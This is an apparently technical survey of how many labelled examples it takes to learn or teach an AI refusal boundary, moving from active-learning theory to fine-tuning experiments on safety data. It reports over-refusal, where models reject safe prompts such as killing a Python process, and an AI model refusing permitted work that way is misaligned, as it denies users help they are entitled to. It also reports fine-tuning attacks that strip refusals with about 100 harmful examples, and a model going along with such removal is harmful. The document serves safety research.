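*On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) restates the main results. For samples of m prompts, the teaching dimension and the extended teaching dimension both equal the smaller of m and the star number. For an infinite class, a learner that asks about collected prompts needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels if the star number is finite. If the star number is infinite, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels for some distributions of prompts, and for these, asking reduces the number of labels by at most a constant factor compared with random examples.

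The two teaching dimensions agree here, although they were 1 and 999 for "exactly one refusal", because a sample can leave prompts out, as any pool of collected prompts does. If a sample contains 999 of the 1,000 prompts, the boundary that refuses the missing prompt refuses nothing in the sample, and even a curator needs all 999 labels to show that.

The single cut-off has a star number of 2. The star number is infinite for linear boundaries on two or more scales and for boundaries that refuse a range of values. According to Hanneke and Yang, Sanjoy Dasgupta had already noticed in 2005 that most classes of interest seem to be unfavourable to a learner that chooses its questions. These are worst-case results, however, and a convenient distribution of prompts can help a lot, as it does for linear boundaries on a sphere.

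### A rare pocket of harmful prompts

Suppose 1,000 prompts are in a fixed order, and the harmful ones form a single run of ten, from 431 to 440. The learner could choose any run of consecutive prompts as the set to refuse. To specify the right run, a curator needs four labeled examples, which are the first and last harmful prompts (431 and 440) and the harmless prompts on either side (430 and 441).

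A learner that knows the run has at least ten prompts can ask about every tenth one. It gets 43 "answer" labels before prompt 440 is labeled "refuse". Asking about prompt 450 shows that the run ends before it, and at most four more questions locate each end. The total for this run is at most 53 questions, but a run near the far end of the order can take up to 108. No other order of questions can guarantee finding a prompt in the run in fewer than 100, because the prompts divide into 100 blocks of ten and each "answer" rules out only one block. If the learner doesn't know how long the run is, it needs all 1,000 labels to be sure that nothing is harmful.

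The disagreement coefficient, θ, reflects the same difficulty. For a run that covers a share w of the prompts, Hanneke calculates θ as the larger of 1/w and 4, which is 100 here because w is 1%. A boundary that misses the true run and refuses a single prompt anywhere else is wrong on only about 1% of prompts, so boundaries with errors of about 1% can differ on any prompt in the range.

Suppose someone gives the learner one harmful prompt, say number 437. The run must then start at one of 437 positions, which takes at most nine questions to find by halving, and end at one of 564, which takes at most ten. Wherever the known prompt lies, the learner needs at most 19 questions, or 20 labels counting the one it was given. With a million prompts and a run of ten, knowing one harmful prompt cuts a search that could take over 100,000 questions to at most 39.

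A learner can also be accurate on average here without having learned anything, because "refuse nothing" has an error rate of exactly 1% before the first question. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, separates the labels a learner needs to find a good boundary from those it needs to verify that the boundary is good. Without the verification requirement, for any class with finite VC dimension and any fixed distribution of prompts, some active method eventually needs fewer labels than a given random-example method for every non-trivial target. Developers of a refusal boundary can rarely use this result, because they want evidence that no harmful pocket remains.

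### What a red-team find is worth

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) studies learners that can ask a person to search for examples as well as label them. Its motivating case is a hate-speech filter, because a random batch of text is unlikely to contain any hate speech, but a person can find some with a simple web search. The paper proves that one example from inside the run reduces the disagreement coefficient to at most 4, however short the run is.

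Their method, LARCH, extends this to several pockets. The learner starts by assuming that nothing is harmful and asks the searcher for a prompt that every remaining boundary gets wrong. If the searcher finds one, the learner allows for more pockets and goes back to asking about prompts that the remaining boundaries classify differently. With k pockets, LARCH needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 15 for five pockets and 0.1% error. The number of labels grows roughly as k³ log(1/ε) + k² log³(1/ε).

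A find is useful if it is a harmful prompt from a pocket the learner has not seen, or a benign prompt from the gap between two pockets it has merged. Another harmful prompt from a known pocket saves at most a few questions. Beygelzimer and colleagues also point out that a mistake right at the edge of a range gives no information about other prompts. Red-teamers therefore help the learner most by finding unrelated kinds of attack, and ordinary reviewers can then label the prompts around each find.

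This count assumes that the learner can tell which prompts are neighbours. If harmful prompts could be scattered anywhere, finding one would reveal only that prompt's label.

### Collected prompts and composed prompts

So far the learner has chosen among prompts that already exist. It could also compose a new prompt and ask for its label, which theorists call a membership query. This doesn't make the rare pocket easier to find, because a composed prompt between 430 and 440 gives the learner no more information than a collected one would. Wang and Dughmi confirm that ranges are hard to learn with either kind of question.

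Composed prompts can greatly reduce the number of labels needed to identify a linear boundary on two scales. Suppose each prompt has two scores and the 1,000 collected prompts lie evenly around a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest. If the candidates are the 1,000 boundaries that each refuse a different single prompt, a pool query rules out only one candidate when the reply is "answer", and the learner may need 999 queries. But a composed prompt with scores far outside the circle falls on the "refuse" side of about half of the candidates, so either reply rules out about half of them. The learner can therefore identify the boundary with about ten composed prompts.

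Nobody has a full account of which classes become easy in this way. Small teaching sets are not enough to make a class easy. Wang and Dughmi construct a class in which two well-chosen composed prompts always settle the labels of any sample, but a learner that has to find those prompts itself needs a number of questions polynomial in 1/ε. They conjecture that easiness depends on whether a fixed number of composed prompts can always halve the labellings still possible.

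Composed prompts also have a practical drawback, because the query that best divides the candidates may make little sense to the person labeling it. Wang and Dughmi trace this problem back to experiments from around 1990. For example, a refusal policy may not settle whether to refuse a prompt halfway between a chemistry exercise and a request for a weapon.

### When a pool can replace composed prompts

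Sharma (2026), in *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?*, asks when a learner can do without composed prompts if it can draw as many unlabelled prompts as it likes. The main theorem covers linear boundaries through a fixed reference point in n dimensions, where only a prompt's direction from that point matters. With an error rate of ε and a failure probability of δ, the number of labels is at most proportional to

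n log³ n × log(n / (εδ)).

This is close to the best possible, since even evenly spread prompts require on the order of n log(1/ε) labels. The theorem has two conditions:

- No flat boundary through the reference point has a positive share of the prompts lying exactly on it.
- Every range of directions, taken together with the opposite range, contains a positive share of the prompts.

Under these conditions, the bound on labels does not depend on how the prompts are distributed. The learner runs a method designed for composed prompts. When the method calls for a particular prompt, the learner waits for a real one in nearly the same or nearly the opposite direction and uses its label instead. The first condition means that few prompts lie very close to any boundary, so the learner can work out how close the direction must be. The second guarantees that a suitable prompt will turn up.

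If either condition fails, there are distributions for which a pool learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels and a learner that composes prompts needs only on the order of log(1/ε). In Sharma's example without the second condition, the prompts fall into m small clusters, and a boundary can separate any one cluster from the others, as on the circle. At an error rate of 1/(4m), a pool learner needs at least m/2 labels, even if it can see unlimited unlabelled prompts and knows their distribution exactly. A learner that composes prompts needs at most 1 + ⌈log₂ m⌉. For 1,000 clusters, the pool learner needs at least 500 labels and the learner that composes prompts needs at most 11.

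### The price in unlabelled prompts

Even when both conditions hold, the learner may have to look through a huge number of prompts before finding a useful one. Sharma proves that in three or more dimensions, for any budget of unlabelled prompts fixed in advance, there is a distribution that meets both conditions but on which the learner still needs at least 1/(10ε) labels, or 1,000 at an error rate of 0.01%.

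The construction again uses clusters, but adds a thin background of informative prompts in all directions. These prompts are so rare that, with 99% probability, the learner exhausts its budget without seeing one.

Learning can also be difficult when prompts follow a well-behaved distribution. Sharma cites a 2024 result by Diakonikolas and colleagues for prompts with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and boundaries that need not pass through the centre. In their hard cases, a learner that uses only a logarithmic number of labels must inspect a number of unlabelled prompts that grows exponentially in roughly 1/ε.

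Ordinary user traffic probably meets neither condition. Many users send the same popular template word for word, so some boundaries pass exactly through a prompt with a positive share of the traffic. Some combinations of features may never occur until an attacker thinks of them. Sharma notes that boundaries are still easy to learn under many distributions that fail the conditions, but the theorem then does not guarantee that more traffic will make up for the prompts nobody has sent.

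In a variant of the theorem, Sharma lets the learner take its questions from one source of prompts and measures its errors on another. The source of questions has to cover all directions, but it can repeat prompts and need not resemble the traffic. Only the first condition still applies to the traffic. This suggests that developers could measure over-refusals and harmful answers on real conversations while drawing prompts for labelling from red-teamers or from a model asked to write unusual combinations.

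All of this assumes linear boundaries on fixed, known features and correct labels. The theorem also counts labels and prompts but not computing time.

### Wrong and disputed labels

CAL and binary search never recheck an answer, so one wrong label can permanently eliminate the intended boundary. If reviewers independently make a mistake 10% of the time, there is only a 35% chance that all ten answers in a search of the severity scale are correct.

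Labeling each prompt several times solves this simple form of the problem. If seven reviewers label each prompt and the majority decides, the chance of a wrong verdict falls to about 0.3% per prompt, and the whole search succeeds about 97% of the time. The search then takes 70 labels instead of ten, still far fewer than 300. The same remedy works for Sharma's pool learner as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong by a fixed margin. Sharma leaves open the case where an adversary places errors where they do the most damage.

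If the best boundary in the class disagrees with a share ν of the labels, for whatever reason, the advantage of asking shrinks. Noise-tolerant versions of CAL remove a boundary only when there is strong statistical evidence that another one is better. Hanneke's 2011 analysis of their convergence gives an excess error, beyond ν, that falls roughly as

ν × √(θd / n)

after n labels, once n is large. Halving the excess error then takes four times as many labels, as it does with random examples. No method can improve on the square root if all it knows about the noise is ν.

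The factor ν still reduces the number of labels needed when labels are mostly reliable. Sharma describes a 2025 bound by Hanneke with a leading term of (ν²/ε²)(d + log(1/δ)), which omits the disagreement coefficient, and a second term of roughly d/ε. With 5% of labels wrong (ν = 0.05) and an accepted excess error of 1% (ε = 0.01), ν²/ε² is 25 and 1/ε is 100. The corresponding factor in the classical guarantee for random examples, which assumes nothing about ν, is 10,000.

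Where the errors fall also matters, because reviewers tend to agree about extreme prompts and split on those near the boundary, which are the ones an active learner queries. Hanneke and Yang study a setting where labels can come arbitrarily close to an even split, but only a limited number of prompts are that ambiguous. In that setting, active learning eventually needs fewer labels than random sampling for every class with a finite VC dimension. When the noise is high, all classes with the same VC dimension need about the same number of labels, so the star number no longer separates easy classes from hard ones. Their method queries the same prompt repeatedly, but stops querying prompts whose labels vary too much to be worth settling.

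More votes cannot settle a question that the policy doesn't address. Zhu proposes instead letting the learner abstain on uncertain cases for a fixed penalty, which restores the logarithmic number of labels without assuming that noise is low. For a refusal boundary, abstaining might mean asking the user to clarify or passing the prompt to a stricter check. The learner then doesn't need labels to find the exact line through a region where reviewers are evenly divided.

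### Asking which of two prompts is more harmful

Reviewers who are unsure whether a prompt deserves refusal may find it easier to say which of two prompts is worse. *Active classification with comparison queries* (2017) adds these comparisons to ordinary labels, assuming that each prompt has an underlying score and the boundary is a cut-off on that score.

A comparison lets the learner infer verdicts that it could not infer from labels alone. Suppose a linear rule depends on two scores, and reviewers say that the prompts at (3, 3) and (4, 5) should both get an answer. From these labels, the learner can infer the same verdict only for prompts on the line segment between them. If reviewers add that (4, 5) is the more harmful of the two, harm must keep falling along the line from (4, 5) through (3, 3), so the learner can also infer "answer" for every prompt farther along that line, such as (2,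 1).

The inference dimension is the smallest k such that, in any set of k prompts, at least one prompt's label follows from the answers about the others. If the learner can ask only for labels, the inference dimension reduces to the star number. If the learner can also ask for comparisons, the dimension is finite for linear boundaries on two scales, and the number of questions needed falls from the order of 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

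The benefit does not automatically extend to more features. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) reports that in three or more dimensions, the worst case again requires on the order of 1/ε labels. It also shows that the worst case is unlikely if the distribution of prompts meets some weak conditions, because a random sample seldom contains the arrangements of prompts that cause it. *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) applies the same average-case argument to learners that receive some wrong answers.

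Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, apply the idea to learning reward functions for simulated robots that match a person's preferences. They keep a sample of the reward models that fit the answers so far, and ask a person to compare two movements only when those models rank the two differently. This is CAL with comparisons in place of labels, and the bound on the number of questions has the same form, growing with the disagreement coefficient, the VC dimension and log(1/ε).

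To keep a false answer from eliminating the correct reward model, the method processes answers in batches and allows for a certain share of each batch to be false. With batches of ten and a share of 20%, a model is kept if it agrees with at least eight answers. The correct model is therefore kept as long as no batch contains more than two false answers, but each batch eliminates fewer wrong models than if a model had to match all ten.

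Comparisons alone cannot specify a refusal boundary. A complete ranking of 1,000 prompts by harm is compatible with every possible cut-off, so the learner still needs up to ten labels to find the right one.

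## How many safety examples fine-tuned models have needed

Researchers have also counted examples in experiments on language models, where nobody can list all the boundaries a model might learn. The published counts range from one example to about 2,000, partly because they measure three different quantities. Some are the number of examples needed to make a model refuse more often when it used to help with harmful requests. Others are the number needed to restore refusals that later training removed. The third kind, which is closest to a teaching set, is the number needed to place the boundary correctly, so that the model refuses what it should and answers the rest. Testing this requires benign prompts as well as harmful ones.

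### Raising refusal

In 2023, many openly available models followed instructions but had little or no safety training. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested how much safety data it would take to make such models safer. They combined 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, with 100 to 2,000 safety examples, and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixtures. The safety prompts came from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote them as instructions and wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals.

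Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. The main measure was a mean harmfulness score that another model assigned to the responses, so the reduction does not translate directly into a refusal rate.

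Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models could evidently learn a refusal boundary that depends on phrasing, even though the intended boundary does not.

The same experiments were an early sign that the placement of examples matters. Bianchi and colleagues tried 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few prompts of this kind. The Alpaca examples kept the model from refusing everything, but they probably did little to keep it from refusing whatever sounds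 violent.

Some of the labels were also wrong. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, sorted the 2,483 examples in the released dataset by type and found needless refusals among them. In one, a user asks for research on the laws on store robberies in Kentucky and gets a lecture about robbery being illegal. If a model refuses similar prompts after training on such examples, it has learned to do so from them.

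Pham and colleagues tested which safety examples work best. In trials with 50 examples of a single type, refusals of harmful prompts reduced harm more than the other types did. They then compared random selection with a method that selects only such refusals, spread evenly over categories of harm. They fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on the chosen examples plus 20,000 Alpaca examples. With no safety examples, the mean harm score was 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4, and about 58% of attack prompts in the SALAD-Bench benchmark succeeded.

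| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced refusals | Attacks that succeed, random | Attacks that succeed, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

By interpolation between the rows, 150 balanced refusals did about as well as 205 random examples on both measures. At 500 examples, the difference was within the margin of error. The reduction from 205 to 150 is small compared with the one on the severity scale, where a curator needed two examples and a random learner about 300. One likely reason is that the method does not select examples by which rival boundaries they rule out. All the chosen examples also carry the label "refuse", so none of them can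 rule out a boundary that refuses too much. Over-refusal on XSTest rose as Pham and colleagues added more examples.

### A thousand examples for reasoning models

The quality of the responses can matter far more than the number of examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 1,000 examples for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They started with about 530,000 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving about 41,000. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each prompt, given the relevant safety policy. GPT-4o scored the results for safety, relevance to the policy and sound reasoning, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000, removing examples from over-represented sources and categories first.

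Training on STAR-1 raised the average share of safe responses on four benchmarks from 35.8% to 90.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 68.4% to 96.1% for one with 32 billion. Wang and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset for reasoning models. That model's average was 67.1% with 1,000 SafeChain examples and 70.6% with 40,000, compared with 93.3% with 1,000 STAR-1 examples. Using 40 times as much SafeChain data added 3.5 percentage points, while switching from 1,000 SafeChain examples to 1,000 from STAR-1 added 26.

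The two datasets contain different prompts, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the responses. Another experiment isolated it by keeping STAR-1's prompts and final answers but deleting the chains of thought. The smallest model's safety rate fell from 90.3% to 54.1%. The deletion helped ordinary chat models, raising Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 91.4% to 97.7%. The safety gained from 1,000 examples therefore depends on whether the responses suit the way the model already produces answers.

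### Restoring refusal with one example

Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals or restore them. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, cite earlier work in which ten harmful examples were enough to compromise a safety-trained GPT model. In their own experiments, they took models that already refused harmful requests, fine-tuned them on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, and then restored refusals by training on a single refusal for ten epochs (passes through the data). That example paired the prompt "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a short apology and advice to follow security guidelines.

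The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts with which each model complied.

| Model | Originally | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

(GPT-4.1 needed ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service does not accept fewer.)

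Zhang and colleagues chose the example by a two-level search like the one in machine teaching. The candidates were 256 harmful prompts in 11 categories, with refusals written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The search trains the corrupted model on candidate selections and looks for the one that minimises

(distance from the original model on harmful prompts) + (distance from the corrupted model on task prompts),

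plus a term that keeps the calculation stable. "Distance" here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two models' probabilities for possible responses differ. The second distance preserves skills that the model gained in fine-tuning, such as writing database queries.

The search helped, but most of the repair did not depend on it. After corruption, Llama 2 7B Chat complied with 95.2% of harmful prompts. Refusals from the 11 specific categories lowered that rate to between 0.6% and 16.4%, and three general refusals lowered it to 0.3% or less.

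### The low-rank explanation

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair through the gradient, the direction in which training on an example pushes the model's weights. They split the gradient for a refusal into components of decreasing size. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 largest components accounted for 92% of the gradient's energy (the sum of the squared component sizes), so the researchers call the gradient low-rank. Changing the corrupted models' weights along only 20 of these directions restored their original level of safety.

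The overlap between examples is more informative than the low rank of the gradient, because any single short text produces a low-rank gradient. In each weight matrix, the rank cannot exceed the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main gradient directions for the selected refusal overlapped with those for the average of the whole candidate set by 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the model. Different refusals therefore push the weights in much the same direction, which Zhang and colleagues report is nearly opposite to the push from harmful examples.

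They also prove that the number of training steps is at most proportional to

r × (ℓ/μ) × log(initial excess loss / accepted excess loss).

Here r is the effective rank of the curvature of the loss, ℓ is a bound on that curvature, and μ describes how steep the loss remains away from its minimum. The number of weights does not appear, which fits the finding that repair took at most ten epochs in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But the theorem only describes how fast the training loss falls, so it does not explain why a model that has learned to refuse a question about security checks also refuses to help with a pipe bomb.

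### A stored boundary

The most plausible explanation is that the original boundary was still in the weights and the example made the model use it again. One prompt labelled "refuse" cannot show where the boundary runs through hundreds of other prompts, but it can be enough if the model is in effect choosing between its original boundary and "answer everything", which disagree about that prompt. This is an extreme case of a default preference, in which earlier training has already specified nearly all of the boundary.

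Several results support the reading that the safety example restored each model's earlier refusal boundary instead of teaching a new one. After training on the same example, Llama complied with none of the harmful prompts, Qwen with 10% and Mistral with 16%. Their original compliance rates were in the same order, which there would be no reason to expect if the example had taught a new boundary. The amount of harmful training also made little difference, since repair brought Mistral's rate to 16.4% after 100 harmful examples and 17.0% after 1,000.

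The example's topic mattered surprisingly little. A refusal to give personal financial advice cut Llama 2's harmful compliance from 95.2% to 15.2%, although it contains nothing about weapons or malware. In another test, the selected example paired the prompt "Tell me something bad." with the reply "I don't understand what you're asking for." That reply is barely a refusal, but the example cut harmful compliance to 0.0% in both Llama models.

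The selection method also assumes that the original model already has the boundary, since it measures each candidate against that model. A curator who wants a boundary that no existing model has could not use this method. The experiment had no control model without safety training, so the results don't show what one refusal would do in such a model.

Pham and colleagues provide indirect evidence from larger numbers of examples. After fine-tuning with 100 random safety examples in the mixture, the base version of Llama 3 had a harm score of 1.80 and the instruction-trained version had 0.83. The paper gives no score for either model without safety examples, so the instruction-trained model may have started lower.

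Even base models may have learned something about refusal, since their training text includes refusals and discussions of harm. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) put three safety demonstrations and two ordinary ones into a prompt for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, without fine-tuning it. The model complied with only 4% to 6% of harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set. The prompt also told the model to avoid harmful content, so the result can't be attributed to the demonstrations alone.

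The difference between one example and several hundred also reflects how the researchers trained the models. Bianchi and colleagues mixed their safety examples with 20,000 examples of compliance, while Zhang and colleagues trained on a single refusal alone, after the harmful fine-tuning. A single refusal among 20,000 ordinary examples would probably have much less effect.

### Whether the repaired models over-refuse

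In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the repaired models kept nearly all their performance on database queries, school mathematics, dialogue summaries and general knowledge, but the tests did not include an over-refusal benchmark. Few of the tested tasks resemble harmful requests, so a model could do well on all of them and still refuse to explain how to kill a computer process.

Some results suggest that repair can go too far. The repaired Llama, Mistral and Qwen models in the table all complied with fewer harmful prompts than the originals, so repair did not exactly restore their refusal boundaries. When the researchers edited the weights directly along the refusal directions, a correction more than 1.2 times the standard size made the model reject benign queries. Adding more safety examples to the repair improved safety little and reduced performance on database queries.

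If most refusal examples change the weights in the same direction, adding more may mainly move the model further in that direction. The model would then refuse more requests near the boundary, harmful or not, as Joad and colleagues saw when they pushed activations along refusal directions.

### The same verdicts in three formats

Kim and Kim measured both kinds of error while they varied the number and format of the examples. They fine-tuned base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful prompts from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. Another model rewrote the response to each harmful prompt in three formats. For a request to research ways of making counterfeit money, these would be:

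- Statement only: an apology and a refusal to help, with no reason.
- Rationale only: an explanation that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties, with no apology or explicit refusal.
- Statement and rationale: the refusal followed by the explanation, which is the usual format in safety data.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples. The table shows how many of XSTest's safe prompts Llama 3.1 8B answered.

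| Safety examples | Statement only | Rationale only | Statement and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 70% | 35% |

With bare refusals, each doubling of the number of examples made over-refusal worse and brought almost no benefit. Compliance with AdvBench's harmful prompts fell only from 3% at 256 examples to 1% at 2,048. With rationales alone, Llama still answered about 70% of the safe prompts at 2,048 examples. As the number of rationales grew from 256 to 2,048, the share of safe prompts answered fell from 75% to 68% for Mistral, from 68% to 60% for Gemma and from 65% to 54% for Qwen. These models still answered more safe prompts than they did with either of the other formats.

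Kim and Kim increased the number of safety examples but kept the rest of the setup the same, so the share of safety examples in the training data grew from a fifth to two-thirds. Over-refusal might have risen less if they had added ordinary examples in proportion.

For a given number of examples, all three formats use the same prompts and call for the same verdicts. The same boundaries therefore fit the examples in every format (in learning theory, the version space is the same), so the difference between 71% and 39% must come from which of those boundaries the model adopts. A teaching set made only of prompts and verdicts leaves out this effect of format.

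Kim and Kim trace the effect to fixed opening phrases, which the model learns to associate with superficial features of the prompt. When they put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama answered 44% of the safe prompts. Varying the refusal statement before each rationale among 15 phrasings raised the share of safe prompts answered from 39% to 55%. With one-sentence rationales, which were about as long as the bare refusals, Llama answered 74%, so length was not the cause.

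Another experiment tested the association with single words. The researchers gave rationales for all 256 harmful prompts, but added a refusal statement only for the about 51 that contained a chosen word. When the word was "shoot", Llama's compliance with 50 benign prompts containing it fell from 88% to 72%, but compliance with benign prompts about drugs or stealing did not fall. The pattern was less clear for "money". Compliance with benign prompts about money fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word, but it also fell to 42% when any of the other words was chosen.

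Fifty-one refusals were therefore enough to make the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts containing the word "shooting". The rule "refuse prompts that mention shooting" fits all the harmful examples. Rationales seem to make the model less likely to adopt this rule, but a benign example with the same word would contradict it directly. The boundary pairs in the next section are based on this idea.

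### How close the experiments come to correct placement

None of these researchers found a number of examples at which a model refused nearly every harmful prompt and answered nearly every benign one. The best results with few examples come from rationales that name the requested action, such as counterfeiting, instead of referring to "this kind of behaviour". After fine-tuning on 256 examples with such rationales, the Llama 3.1 8B base model answered 80% of XSTest's safe prompts and complied with 4% of AdvBench's harmful ones. Meta's instruction-tuned version answered 85% and complied with 7%. A few hundred well-written examples can therefore bring a base model close to a commercially developed one, at least on these benchmarks.

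On harder tests, 256 examples were much less effective. The Llama model trained on ordinary rationales complied with 2% of the prompts in AdvBench, but 25% in HarmBench and 29% in SORRY-Bench. The latter two cover a wider range of harmful requests. XSTest is narrow too, since it mainly checks whether a model mistakes alarming words for harmful intent. A model could pass it and still put the refusal boundary in the wrong place for political prompts.

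The scores also depend on how strictly a judge defines an answer. On XSTest, Kim and Kim counted a response as a refusal if it contained any disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it then gave the information. By that standard, Llama trained on rationales answered 71% of the safe prompts. A more lenient judge scored the same responses at 81%, and human reviewers scored them at 74%. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore come from the judging alone.

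Benign examples can reduce over-refusal, but in the STAR-1 experiments they also lowered safety somewhat. All 1,000 prompts in that dataset are harmful, so only the model's existing tendency to answer keeps it from refusing everything. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write benign variants of the prompts and kept 915 after filtering. Across two models, adding such examples raised the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models did not refuse from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. Even with nearly 2,000 examples, the models still refused some safe prompts and responded unsafely to some harmful ones.

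The training objective may explain part of the difficulty. A teaching set works only if the learner fits every example, but ordinary fine-tuning minimises an average loss, which can be low even when the model gets a few unusual examples wrong. *Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) replaces part of that average with a separate constraint for each prompt. These constraints set a minimum probability of refusal for every harmful prompt and a maximum for every benign one. Within those limits, training keeps the model's answers close to those of a helpful reference model.

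Each example has its own weight, which grows for as long as the model violates that example's constraint. One benign prompt among many refusals can therefore gain enough influence to satisfy its constraint, where ordinary training might require several copies of the prompt. The method can also relax individual constraints for a penalty, so that a mislabelled prompt does not distort the whole boundary. The constraints cover only the training prompts, so they cannot distinguish between boundaries that classify all of those prompts the same way.

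## How curators should choose harmful and benign examples

The fine-tuning experiments mostly used examples of what to refuse, and many of the models learned to refuse too much. The theory of teaching sets suggests starting instead from the wrong rules a model might learn, and choosing examples that eliminate them. For a curator, that means:

1. List plausible rival rules, such as rules that depend on a keyword, the topic, the tone or the user's stated purpose.
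2. For each rival, find a prompt on which it gives a different verdict from the intended rule.
3. Choose prompts greedily, each time taking the one that eliminates the most remaining rivals.
4. Prefer the mildest harmful prompts and the riskiest benign ones.
5. Cover every separate region of harmful prompts.
6. Train several models on the examples, and label prompts on which they disagree.
7. Stop according to a rule chosen in advance.

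Researchers have tested most of these steps only separately, and some only on classifiers of harmful content.

### Finding the rival rules

Existing tests of over-refusal are a good source of rival rules. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts of ten types, each of which resembles unsafe prompts in a different way. Some use a word with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), some describe violence in a video game, and some ask for the private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". Without the counterparts, a model that answers everything would get a perfect score.

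Llama 2 70B, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. It refused to explain how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, although it usually recognised such safe contexts. Röttger and colleagues attribute such failures to lexical overfitting, an excessive sensitivity to certain words. GPT-4, by contrast, rarely refused because of violent words, but it fully refused 52% of the questions about fictional characters' private details. A curator therefore has to look for the rival rules each model tends to follow.

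Harmful training prompts can also create rival rules because they contain harmless wording. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. A model that learns to refuse it may also refuse other prompts with phrases such as "create a video" or "can you help me". To find these cues, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training prompt and keep the rest. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to get documents from one legally. An uncensored Llama 3 model refused 4% of these harmless versions before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone.

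Xue and colleagues then trained a model with 248 benign prompts of this kind and compared it with one trained with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The model trained with matched prompts refused 21% of the benign requests in the Koala test set, against 57% for the Alpaca model, but it failed to refuse 8.0% of harmful SORRY-Bench prompts, against 1.4%. The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of matching, since the Alpaca model also refused 96% of school mathematics problems, whereas Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals with Alpaca data without making their models refuse everything.

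### Eight prompts about location tracking

Suppose the intended rule is to refuse help with following someone's movements without that person's knowledge. A curator might list six rivals:

- **Keyword:** refuse every prompt that contains "track".
- **Topic:** refuse every prompt about location tracking.
- **Tone:** refuse every angry prompt.
- **Purpose:** refuse secret tracking unless the user gives a caring reason.
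- **Other people:** refuse every request to see another person's location.
- **Phones only:** refuse secret tracking through a phone, but not by other means.

The table shows which of these rules each of eight prompts would eliminate.

| Prompt | Verdict | Rivals eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| An angry user wants to track an ex-partner's phone in secret | refuse | none |
| An angry user wants to hide a tracker in an ex-partner's car | refuse | phones only |
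| A worried user wants to see a partner's location through the partner's phone, unnoticed, to know the partner is safe | refuse | keyword, tone, purpose |
| A calm user wants to follow a colleague's car with a hidden device, and gives no reason | refuse | keyword, tone, phones only |
| A family wants to share locations, and everyone has agreed | answer | topic, other people |
| A user wants to check a bag for a hidden tracker | answer | keyword, topic |
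| A user who is furious about losing a phone wants to find it | answer | topic, tone |
| A user wants to mix a music track | answer | keyword |

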